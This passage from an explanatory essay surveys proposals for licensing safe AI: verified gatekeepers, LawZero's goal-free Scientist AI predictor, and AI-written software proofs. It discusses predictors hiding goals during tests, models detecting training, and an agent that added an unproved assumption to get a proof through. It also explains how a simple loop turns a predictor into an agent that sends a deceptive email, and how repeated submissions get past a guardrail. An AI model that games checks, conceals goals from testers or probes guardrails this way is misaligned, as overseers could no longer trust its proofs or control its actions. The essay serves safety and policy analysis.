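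A cautious regulator could demand a certificate that holds for a range of world models. The formula (9/11)^x works for any chance of a rise of 0.55 or more, but it gives a risk of 13% at level 10. To allow for this uncertainty about the model and still get the risk below 2%, the operator would have to double the starting reserve to at least 20 units. If the range had to include 0.5, no starting level would be enough.

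The operator could also ask for a shorter guarantee. Even if the chance of a rise is only 0.5, the risk of running out within 20 hours from level 10 is about 2.7%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest licensing a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A guarantee for a fixed period is easier to prove, but it limits the risk only within that period, and the total risk grows with each renewal.

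The guarantee weakens if the world model itself may be wrong. If the probability of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability after a thousand steps is only 37%. The real probability could be much higher, since most errors in a model do no harm, but the certificate would not prove it.

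A monitor would help, but it might need several hundred hours to detect that the true chance was 0.55. Over 100 hours, the reserve should rise about 55 times in that case and about 60 times if the world model is right, and luck alone often moves the count by 5 in either direction. Switching to the backup controller whenever the reserve got low would also be sensible.

### Proofs for each action

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a variant in which an untrusted AI can recommend any action but must supply a proof that the action is safe. A trusted machine checks the proof and acts only if it is valid, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI as a whole. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that such a system could not prove something false,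 however clever it became.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it will follow certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to physical equipment. In their plan for stopping a bioterrorist, DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety, and the chips in data centres would run only certified programs.

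They expect that most of the software in such a system would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example in which researchers trained a network to add binary numbers and an automated tool extracted its method as a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. Addition is much simpler than diagnosing an illness, and an extracted program is useful only if it captures what made the network good at the task.

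This variant would need a different licence from ARIA's. The regulator would license the trusted machines and the rules they enforce, and anyone could connect any AI to them. Tegmark and Omohundro compare it to drug approval, except that hardware would enforce the rules automatically. In the talk, Tegmark proposed outlawing AGI that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, as the law already does for drugs with no figures on side effects. His proposal is close to the licence that could follow an agent ban. But the figures for a drug come from trials on patients, so the comparison supports requiring a number more than requiring a proof.

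Checking a single action is easier than checking a whole system, because the proof only has to cover the current situation. But actions that are each safe on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose an untrusted AI sells electricity from the battery in the earlier example. The gatekeeper allows any sale that leaves at least 10 units, because the risk of running out from that level is 1.7% if no more sales follow. If the AI sells every unit above 10 as soon as it appears, the reserve can't build up and the battery is certain to run out, after about 800 hours on average.

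The regulator could fix this by including the AI's later sales in the world model, or by capping the total risk from all its actions. Either way, the gatekeeper has to reason about the AI's future behaviour, which checking one action at a time was supposed to avoid.

### Modelling cells and people

The most common objection is that nobody can write the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework moves the problem without solving it. Developers would still have to convince everyone that the world model matched the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what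 much of the genetic material in the human body does.

The state of simulation supports this. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of about two billion atoms, which they had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has trillions of more complicated cells.

Andrew Dickson made a similar criticism in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, writing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro replied in the discussion that physicists do have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, which excludes black holes and the early universe, and that engineers have reliable models built on it. Other readers disagreed about how much this helps. One pointed out that engineers use different approximations for different problems, often take them from experiments,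 and add large safety margins for whatever the approximations miss. That seems a fair description of engineering, and a regulator can't license a system based on equations that nobody can solve.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them. And if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible.

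The second reply is the best of these because a regulator could publish the assumptions and let outsiders attack them, which is hard to do with a developer's general confidence in its tests. The third is weaker because an attacker's model of the world only has to be good enough to find one plan that works, while the model behind a certificate has to cover every plan the system might try.

Narrower guarantees avoid much of this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That machine needs a list of dangerous sequences and a way to recognise them, but no model of the human body. It would not protect against a new pathogen missing from the list.

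### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to define harm. One reader in the discussion of Dickson's essay thought it realistic to prove that a program behaves as its author intended, even under attack, but not to prove that it will damage nothing else. The reader gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every way every other system could fail.

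Omohundro's own plan in the same discussion is mainly to protect the other systems. If engineers proved that databases, power stations and encryption could withstand attack, a gatekeeper would not have to anticipate every way of harming them. This seems more practical than defining harm in general. But replacing the world's software would take years, and until then a regulator could not assume that the systems around a licensed agent were secure.

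Dalrymple suggests that the specification limit the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The AI would then not be blamed for every accident that happens near it. But an AI that answered emergency calls could ignore them all and still meet the specification, because the callers would have been no better off with an idle system. The specification would also have to define what the AI must achieve, and the regulator would have to decide how many missed calls are acceptable.

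Engineers routinely write specifications for limited properties, such as keeping a robot at a safe distance from people. A regulator could begin with those and license a system only for tasks where a few such rules covered most of the danger. General agents would have to wait longer, because their work could involve almost any kind of harm.

### The cost of finding proofs

Hatfield-Dodds also argued in the talk that neural networks are far too big to verify. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, well beyond what current tools can usefully handle. Because computers round their numbers, a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the machine that runs the network. For comparison, engineers reported in 2023 that proving the correctness of one design for dividing numbers took 7.5 hours of computing, after they had broken the problem into easier pieces.

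Verification also has theoretical limits. Young proves in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every large case of an NP-complete problem.

This limits what a regulator could promise to applicants, but it does not rule out the licence. The result is about the hardest cases, and developers can choose to build systems that are easier to verify. Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software if they design software they can verify. Dalrymple planned to train controllers to be easy to verify, and hoped eventually to produce software that carried out exactly the calculation the proof described. It is not yet known how much performance developers would lose by keeping to verifiable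 networks.

### When the search for a controller exploits the model

Some critics of an earlier version of Dalrymple's plan warned that if the controller has to do something difficult, finding it may take an AI system about as capable as the one people were worried about. That system would look for any plan that passed the check, including plans that pass only because the world model is wrong. Choosing among controllers can have the same effect, even without bad intent. If developers test a hundred controllers against one flawed model, the one that passes most easily may be the one whose risks the model underestimates most.

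Dalrymple's answer is to check each plan against a set of world models and reject it if it fails in any of them. Ideally, the set would be broad enough that every harmful plan looked harmful in at least one model. But small changes to the set can determine whether certification is possible. In the battery example, a useful certificate is possible if every model puts the chance of a rise at 0.55 or more, but if the set extends down to 0.5, no controller can meet a guarantee that has to last indefinitely. A regulator would want to see the method work on small problems, with opponents trying to get harmful plans past it, before relying on it for a licence.

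### What AI proof search changed by 2026

The objection about cost has weakened most since these proposals appeared. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro could cite systems that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one mathematical library, up from 56.5% two years earlier. People had already proved those theorems, but by late 2026 AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of major open problems.

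This progress doesn't automatically carry over to AI controllers. A famous conjecture usually takes a few lines to state, while a theorem about a neural network has to include all its weights. A short proof may not exist, or the theorem may be false because the controller is unsafe. But with a good proof search, finding out takes much less work, so developers can try many more designs.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for ARIA's programme from May 2026, puts more weight on neural certificates. These do the same job as the danger score for the battery, but a neural network learns the formula. Nobody could write such a formula by hand for a power grid with thousands of changing quantities, but it may be possible to train one, and checking it takes far less work than finding it. The revised plan also moves money away from adapting frontier models and gives up on an early international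 agreement to use gatekeepers.

As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specification and the assumptions around it, which people still have to understand and audit. A licensing office would therefore need fewer logicians and more people who know how grids, hospitals or laboratories fail. It could also face a backlog, because AI can write world models much faster than experts can read them. Ammann wants tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and unusual cases first. A regulator would have to test those tools too, by planting errors in a model and checking whether auditors found them.

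The programme's first target is now cybersecurity. Software is a good place to start because a computer's behaviour is much easier to describe exactly than a patient's. An earlier American military programme built systems with formally verified software, including a crewed helicopter, and Ammann reports that the verified parts withstood attacks by experts. This is good evidence that proofs can protect software, though those specifications covered the behaviour of programs, not the consequences of an agent's decisions.

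Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify models of epidemics, the climate and the economy for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent epidemic model can still be wrong about how people will behave. A regulator could use the consistency check to reject models that contradict themselves, but would need evidence from real outbreaks before licensing an agent to act on an epidemic model.

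## Licensing predictors trained to have no goals

A regulator could also specify the training objective, by licensing predictors that estimate what is true and have no goals of their own. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI. It comes from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had suggested Scientist AI a few months earlier, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, as a safer path than the general agents that leading companies were building.

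The predictor takes a statement and background information, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making it honest only requires changing the training objective and the way developers process the data. The network could be the same kind that language models use now. A whitelist could therefore specify the training objective and the data processing, and leave developers free to choose the network.

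### Separating claims from facts

Language models learn from text that people wrote for purposes such as selling or persuading. A model that learns to continue this text can pick up those purposes along with the facts. LawZero would rewrite the text before training. Each record would then be either a fact that someone measured, computed or proved, or a communication act, meaning that a particular source said something at a particular time.

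Take an invented sentence from a manufacturer's website:

> Our batteries never catch fire.

An ordinary language model would learn to produce sentences like this one. After rewriting, the record would be:

> On 3 March 2026, the manufacturer's website stated: "Our batteries never catch fire."

The statement that the manufacturer says its batteries are safe is true even if the batteries burn. Whether they burn is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. A user can ask whether the batteries are safe or whether the manufacturer would say so, and get different answers. The predictor treats goals the same way. If a robot in a novel begs its owner not to switch it off, the predictor has to explain why an author wrote that, and gets no reward for begging.

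In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would start to repeat these claims, while one trained on the rewritten text would learn more about the people making them, without necessarily treating the claims as true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), sets out the theory behind the design. The theory requires the training procedure to consider the truth of a claim as one possible explanation for why someone made it. The predictor therefore practices judging facts even in fields where nearly all the evidence is what people have said.

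They set requirements for the rewriting software but don't supply a finished algorithm. When it is unclear whether a record is a fact or a claim, the software should treat it as a communication act, because a false claim labelled as a fact would count as certain evidence. A regulator would have to publish rules for disputed cases. For example, a drug company's trial results could count as measurements or as the company's claims about its measurements, and the choice could change the predictor's conclusions about the drug.

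### Training toward what the evidence justifies

The Bayesian posterior is the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from stated initial beliefs and taking all the evidence into account. Suppose the initial probability that the batteries are fireproof is 50%. Suppose also that 90% of companies with fireproof batteries advertise the fact, and 60% of companies with flammable ones make the same claim. After seeing the advertisement, the probability is

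> (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

The claim is only weak evidence because so many companies would make it even if it were false. If the batteries then pass a laboratory test that 99% of fireproof batteries and 20% of flammable ones pass, the probability that they are fireproof rises to about 88%.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that gives a perfect score only to a predictor whose answers all match the posterior. No computer can calculate the posterior for every statement about the world, so the trained network will only approximate it. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. An auditor can read these statements.

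An honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong, because its answers depend on the evidence and on its initial beliefs, which are meant to be neutral and to favour simpler explanations. Bengio and colleagues leave out the possibility that someone chooses the initial beliefs or the data to make the honest answers harmful. A licence would have to address that possibility by covering both the initial beliefs and the data.

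### Never rewarding the effects of a prediction

Some predictions change what they predict. Suppose the public asks how likely a bank is to fail this month. If the predictor answers 2%, customers leave their money in the bank, and it has about a 2% chance of failing. If the predictor answers 99%, customers rush to withdraw and the bank almost certainly fails. Either forecast would be accurate once published. But if developers trained the predictor by scoring its forecasts against what happened next, the usual scoring rules would slightly favour 99%, because the outcome is closer to certain, and so would reward the predictor for causing a bank run.

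LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a more familiar version of this problem. Companies train their models to be pleasing assistants, which teaches the models to "care" about the effects of their answers and leads them to flatter users.

Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on an answer's effects. The predictor trains on a fixed set of records. It can still learn to answer hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 99%. When either of two forecasts would come true if published, the scaffolding chooses between them using rules that auditors can read, such as picking the less harmful one.

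The prohibition also covers how a developer chooses the final version. A company that trained ten predictors and released the one its test customers liked best would be selecting for effects, even if the training code were perfect, so inspectors would need to see records of that choice. Competition between companies could produce similar selection over several years if flattering predictors sold better, and rules for one company's training would not prevent that.

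### The 2026 theorem

The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It covers one harm at a time, such as the system escaping human oversight, and the designer must name that harm. A guardrail withholds any answer if the predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of the harm by more than a set amount. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would still raise the risk too far above the level for a system that never answers.

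Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training score. Two numbers then matter:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts.
- C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

> probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share can't exceed C × R, so the average over all the bands can't exceed it either.

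The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that C and R are small, and nobody has measured either for a real predictor. With the same R, a C of a billion would give a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing.

The paper argues that R is likely to be small because serious harm would take many errors that all support the same plan, while almost all predictors make errors that don't fit together. Bengio made the same argument in a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The paper argues that C is also likely to be small because training contains no signal that points toward harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. In an appendix that makes the rarity argument more precise, the share of predictors that are dangerous shrinks exponentially with the number of questions a predictor can answer, but this result weakens if the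 dangerous errors barely affect the training score.

The safety case also assumes that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious risk, as the electricity sales did in the battery example. The theorem also measures risk by the posterior, so a hazard that left no trace in the evidence would not count. Certificates that hold relative to a world model have a similar limit.

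A weaker result doesn't depend on C being small. With enough training, the predictor's answers approach the posterior, and it becomes as safe as an honest predictor. But this result describes the limit of training, and every real developer has to stop before reaching it.

### Errors with a shared cause

Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in total. If each error had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^-20,000. They add that the theorem does not assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative.

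A toy example shows why independence matters. Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to underestimate the danger on each of twenty questions, and the probability of doing so is 0.1 per question. If the errors are independent, the chance of all twenty is 0.1^20, or 10^-20. Now suppose there is also a 0.001 chance of a single fault that causes all twenty errors together. The chance of disaster is then about 0.001, which is 10^17 times higher.

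The rewriting software might, for example, label one industry's safety claims as facts, or the data might contain no accidents of a certain kind. A network might also rely on the same few internal features whenever it judges risk, so that one bad feature spoils every judgment. LawZero would class some of these faults as honest mistakes, which its safety case doesn't cover, but a regulator would still have to worry about them.

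An extreme case is a predictor that gives every question the same probability. If a developer used it to screen a chatbot, the guardrail would approve every reply, because the predicted risk of releasing a reply would always equal the predicted risk of withholding it. Testers would catch this predictor at once, and it would have a poor training score. But R is the worst share in any band, so one band full of nearly constant predictors could make the general bound useless for screening. The appendix partly avoids this by treating each band separately. A regulator could also require the guardrail to block any reply whose predicted risk is above a fixed level. If that level were below 50%, a guardrail whose predictor answered 50% to everything would block every reply.

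### What an examiner could test

An examiner could check how a developer built the predictor much more easily than the two numbers in the bound.

| Assumption | What an examiner could check | What they would take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The data separate facts from claims | A sample of records, looking for claims labelled as facts | That the remaining errors do not cluster around one hazard |
| Only the posterior gets a perfect score | The mathematics, and answers to small problems with a known posterior | That the network comes close on large problems |
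| Training never rewards effects | The code, the logs and how the developer chose the final version | That no indirect signal gets in |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | Whether answers agree across paraphrases and translations | That they still do on subjects with few measurements |
| Dangerous predictors are rare (R) | Searches for dangerous predictors within narrow bands | That an unsuccessful search means there are few |
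| Training does not favour them (C) | Many small training runs, comparing the dangerous share before and after | That large predictors behave like small ones |
| Honest answers are safe behind the guardrail | Simulations of long series of answers for each named harm | That the simulations include the real hazards |

Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but could not certify it. Testing the final probability directly would be impractical, because it would take too many training runs. If an examiner trained 300 predictors from different random starting points and found no dangerous ones, this would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of runs produce a dangerous predictor. Showing that fewer than one in a million do would take about three million runs with no dangerous predictors.

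The examiner would also have to recognise a dangerous predictor. If the network had acquired a hidden goal, it might behave well whenever it detected a test. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to either reveal the goal in the Explainer's statements or keep up a pattern of errors, which training penalises. They acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem of extracting what a network knows, because some of its internal beliefs may be impossible to put into words.

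A regulator could sensibly use the theorem as a reason for the construction rules, and put the objective on a whitelist once small predictors had passed these tests. Printing a probability on the licence would be a mistake, because no one could yet justify the figure.

### Prototypes and criticisms

LawZero's two 2026 papers on the design don't report results from a working predictor. In the March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues write that work is under way and that LawZero will evaluate each component at increasing scale. In November, Be Giant still described the system as something researchers were building.

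LawZero has published one related experiment, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by blanking out parts of the activity or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Given labelled examples, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes blank out parts of a model's activity during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. The experiment provides evidence about how difficult testing is, but it doesn't show whether Scientist AI works.

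A first experiment could train an existing language model further on rewritten data, which would take little compute and which Bengio and colleagues think could provide evidence for the approach. The design, however, starts from random weights, because a model trained on ordinary text might already have picked up human goals. A full-sized predictor would therefore need a full-sized training run, which MIRI's draft treaty would allow only by special exemption.

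The published criticisms mostly concern the 2025 version of the design. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with a plan that includes building an agent. The 2026 predictor only gives probabilities for statements, so somebody else would have to propose the plan, and the guardrail could refuse to rate it. This helps, but safety then depends on the guardrail and on whoever writes the plans.

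The essay also argues that nobody can learn what causes what from observation alone, so a system that never acts will be a poor scientist. A commenter replied that some assumptions help a lot, such as that causes usually come before their effects and that what people say about causes is usually right. The critic answered that this would make the system an index of human knowledge. I think the stronger reply is that the training data would include experiments.

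A predictor can learn about causes from the results of interventions that people have already carried out, such as medical trials and laboratory studies. It would still have to wait for people to run any new experiment.

### How a short program makes the predictor an agent

Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. Suppose a concert promoter wants to sell out a hall. A short program could do the following:

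1. Store the goal, "the hall sells out by Friday".
2. Ask an ordinary language model for a list of possible actions.
3. Ask the predictor how likely the goal is if the promoter takes each action.
4. Carry out the action with the highest probability, using the promoter's email account.
5. Add the result to the stored notes and go back to step 2.

Suppose the predictor gives 30% for an honest advertisement, 45% for a discount, and 60% for an email falsely claiming that only ten seats are left. A line of code in the program picks the option with the largest number, so the program sends the false email. Every answer was honest, and the predictor had no preference about ticket sales. The promoter supplied the goal, and the program acted on it. The predictor's lack of memory between questions makes no difference because the program keeps the notes.

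A more accurate predictor makes this loop better at doing whatever its user wants, so greater accuracy does not make the loop safer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, which may be true of the predictor's own errors.

The loop also undermines the argument from rarity, because a program that tries many actions can search for the errors in one predictor, even if dangerous combinations of errors are rare among predictors. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a program that submits 3,000 different harmful actions has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues' safety case doesn't cover hostile questions or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

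Restricting the questions would help only a little. Fornasiere and colleagues hope that a public version could be safe if users could ask only factual questions, not how agents would behave, and if another copy of the system filtered out harmful requests. But "if this program runs, will it unlock the server?" is a factual question about software, and a hacking loop would need little beyond answers to such questions. A regulator also could not ban comparisons between actions, because a doctor choosing between three treatments needs the same kind of comparison as the promoter's program.

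### What the licence would have to cover

The licence would have to regulate what people connect to the answers. An invented clause might read:

> No one may connect a licensed predictor to software that selects and carries out actions unless the Authority has approved the combined system. The licence holder must keep the predictor's weights on approved servers and release its answers only through the guardrail in Schedule 2.

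The weights have to stay on approved servers because anyone with a copy could remove the guardrail. The clause also has to bind customers, since the promoter's program could run on a laptop and send the predictor nothing but questions. It would be harder to decide what to do about a person who carries out every suggestion without reading it. A regulator could reasonably leave ordinary advice alone and require a real human decision only for specified actions, such as moving large sums of money or changing the controls of a power station.

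Schedule 2 would list the harms that the guardrail checks for. If it listed only mass casualties, the promoter's false email would pass. It would also need to limit the risk from each answer, the total risk from a series of answers, and how often a user can resubmit a refused request. Withholding an answer, which Bengio and colleagues assume is the cautious choice, can itself do harm, as with the AI that answered emergency calls. For some uses, the schedule would therefore have to specify a safe fallback, such as calling a doctor.

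LawZero's first product may not fit under this licence. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models. If the existing model is an agent, it would still be an agent with an honest guardrail added, so a ban would cover it. After the ban, regulators might license the predictor as a gatekeeper for agents in areas where nobody can write a formal world model. Because it would offer estimates rather than the proofs ARIA's gatekeeper offers, regulators would probably want to restrict it to reversible actions.

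Bengio now believes developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026. The theorem published that summer does not cover such an agent. Until another theorem does, a developer who wanted to build one would need a separate licence, with its own evidence about the whole system.

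## Whether states and companies would accept a less capable permitted design

Licensing only well-understood designs will work only if people are willing to use them. If these designs do less than those built mainly for capability, companies that keep to them will lose business, and governments that enforce the restriction may fall behind rivals that don't. Nobody has measured how large the capability gap would be, but there are good reasons to expect one.

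### Why agents should outperform tools

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI agents will beat tool AIs, which only supply information and leave every action to people. LawZero's predictor would be a tool AI.

Part of the argument is that the faster an AI works, the larger the share of time a company saves by taking people out of the process. If an AI takes ten hours to plan a delivery schedule and a manager takes one hour to approve it, removing the manager saves 9% of the time. If a better AI plans the schedule in six minutes, removing the manager saves 91%. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay, speeding up the rest of the system can never make it more than twice as fast.

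People who work with an AI can also make its results worse. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, and people now mostly help by preparing openings.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Similarly, an AI that picks its next experiment can learn more from a hundred experiments than from a hundred that somebody else chose. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. The proof covers only performance, and it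 assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

An agent ban would take away only some of these advantages. Gwern's list of useful actions starts with choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, which transformers already do inside the network. It ends with running experiments in the world, which a licensed predictor could not do. Critics of the essay reply that most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict fixed data, and that the parts that make it an agent add comparatively little. If they are right, a licensed predictor would keep most of the ability. But it would also be easy to turn back into an agent, as happened with the concert promoter's program.

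In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, building researchers' own understanding of a problem into programs helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing eventually won by a wide margin. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, and much the same happened in speech recognition and computer vision.

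This history counts against a whitelist, which would limit developers to methods that theorists already understand. It counts less against a certificate, because the developer can train the controller in any way that works. But the world model is still a problem, because people have to be able to read it. Dalrymple quotes Sutton on this and agrees that programmers should not write the model's concepts by hand. ARIA instead wanted a general language in which experts and AI could build models together. Auditors would still have to understand the result, and Sutton's examples suggest that a model simple enough for them to understand would eventually fall behind a more complex one.

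But Sutton's argument depends on computing becoming cheaper. He says that if the amount of computing stayed constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. MIRI's draft treaty would cap the computing used in each training run, so carefully engineered designs would be more competitive than they are today, at least against designs from developers who obeyed the cap.

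### Where a guarantee is worth more than performance

A customer may prefer a weaker system if it comes with a guarantee. Dalrymple expected gatekeepers to allow AI to be used in areas where unreliable systems are now hard to sell, such as running infrastructure, and sought early trials in fields where distrust was already limiting automation. Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, similarly says that one of the harms of poor verification is that useful AI goes unused because people don't trust it.

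Suppose a grid operator can choose between an unrestricted controller that saves £50 million a year and a certified one that saves £35 million. A major blackout would cost £2 billion, and the chance of causing one in a given year is 1% with the unrestricted controller and 0.1% with the certified one. Expected blackout costs are then £20 million a year with the unrestricted controller and £2 million with the certified one. After subtracting these, the certified controller is worth £33 million a year and the unrestricted one £30 million.

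But if the operator has to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the unrestricted controller is worth £48 million a year to it and the certified one about £35 million. Companies will therefore choose designs with guarantees much more often if they have to pay for the harm they cause, as they would under the strict liability that Aguirre proposes.

Guarantees matter much less where mistakes do little harm. A company that uses AI to draft advertisements or build video games can fix most errors afterwards, and will probably choose the more capable system. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always remain.

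### What verification cost in 2025 and 2026

Developing a permitted design includes proving things about it, which used to take an enormous amount of work. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), proving the correctness of the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took 22 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a program that translates code for computers to run, took six person-years and were eight times longer than the program.

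AI has cut these costs quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny test that asked only for proofs, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

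Each attempt now costs little for short programs. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests proofs about systems software, GPT-5 proved 56% of the tasks at an average of $0.52 each. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often, but the researchers thought many developers could not afford it. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that writes formal specifications for programs and uses a separate tool, Frama-C, to check the programs against them. Each program took an average of 28 minutes and cost $0.62. By comparison, people had spent five months specifying and verifying one program that reads security certificates, though that program was harder than the average one in the test.

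The most impressive result so far is in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which describes using AI agents to verify the whole kernel of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The work took the two researchers 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, which cover 6,657 lines of code. Although xv6 wasn't designed to be verified, the researchers changed almost nothing in it apart from fixing the bugs they found, so verifying it reduced its performance little or not at all.

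Proofs that take little work also make it easier to keep a licence up to date, since a certificate lapses whenever the developer changes the system. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved to a new version of xv6, an agent repaired the proofs, typically in 35 minutes. The slowest repair took about 12 hours because the new code did something the old specification didn't cover.

Larger projects remain difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write and verify 43 software projects with several interacting parts. The best agent finished 27 and proved nothing on the hardest ones. Agents sometimes succeeded by replacing an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. If the specification doesn't mention speed, the simpler program may be slower. Developers who need a licence would have the same incentive to choose designs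 that are easy to verify, even if they perform worse.

The effort needed to write proofs has fallen much faster than the human effort needed to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed about 160,000 words of instructions, and near the end an agent told them that one of their main theorems was useless. The theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. In another case, an agent got past a bug it hadn't noticed by changing the kernel's code and adding an unproved assumption.

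*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of using AI to write verified security software, describes similar failures. One encryption component was correct for only one of its possible settings, but its proof was still valid because nobody had specified the others. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics papers into a form computers can check, had completed the AI and computer stages for several papers, but people had checked few of the translations.

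These figures are for ordinary software, not neural networks acting in the world. They show that proof search is becoming affordable, but they don't measure how much performance a general AI system would lose by being limited to what people can verify.

An agent ban could also undo much of the saving. General agents wrote the proofs for xv6, in 492 sessions that started another 2,765 runs by assistant agents. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that an ordinary coding agent did better than systems built specially for proofs. A ban that exempted only mathematical AI that works with a proof checker would rule out these agents. Verification might then become more expensive just as licensing made it compulsory.

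### A model of two rivals

Governments would also have to consider what their rivals might do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) includes a simple model in which two players, which could be countries or companies, each choose between safe and unrestricted designs. For T years, a player that chooses safe designs uses highly capable AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. After that, it should be possible to use AI's full potential safely.

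The model measures outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. An accident with AI is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with unrestricted AI that works as intended is worth 1. ARIA chose these inputs:

- The chance of an accident is 0.6% with safe designs and 50% with unrestricted ones.
- A player who chooses safe designs alone wins 5% of races.
- A player who loses to an unrestricted rival keeps 10% of the value of winning.
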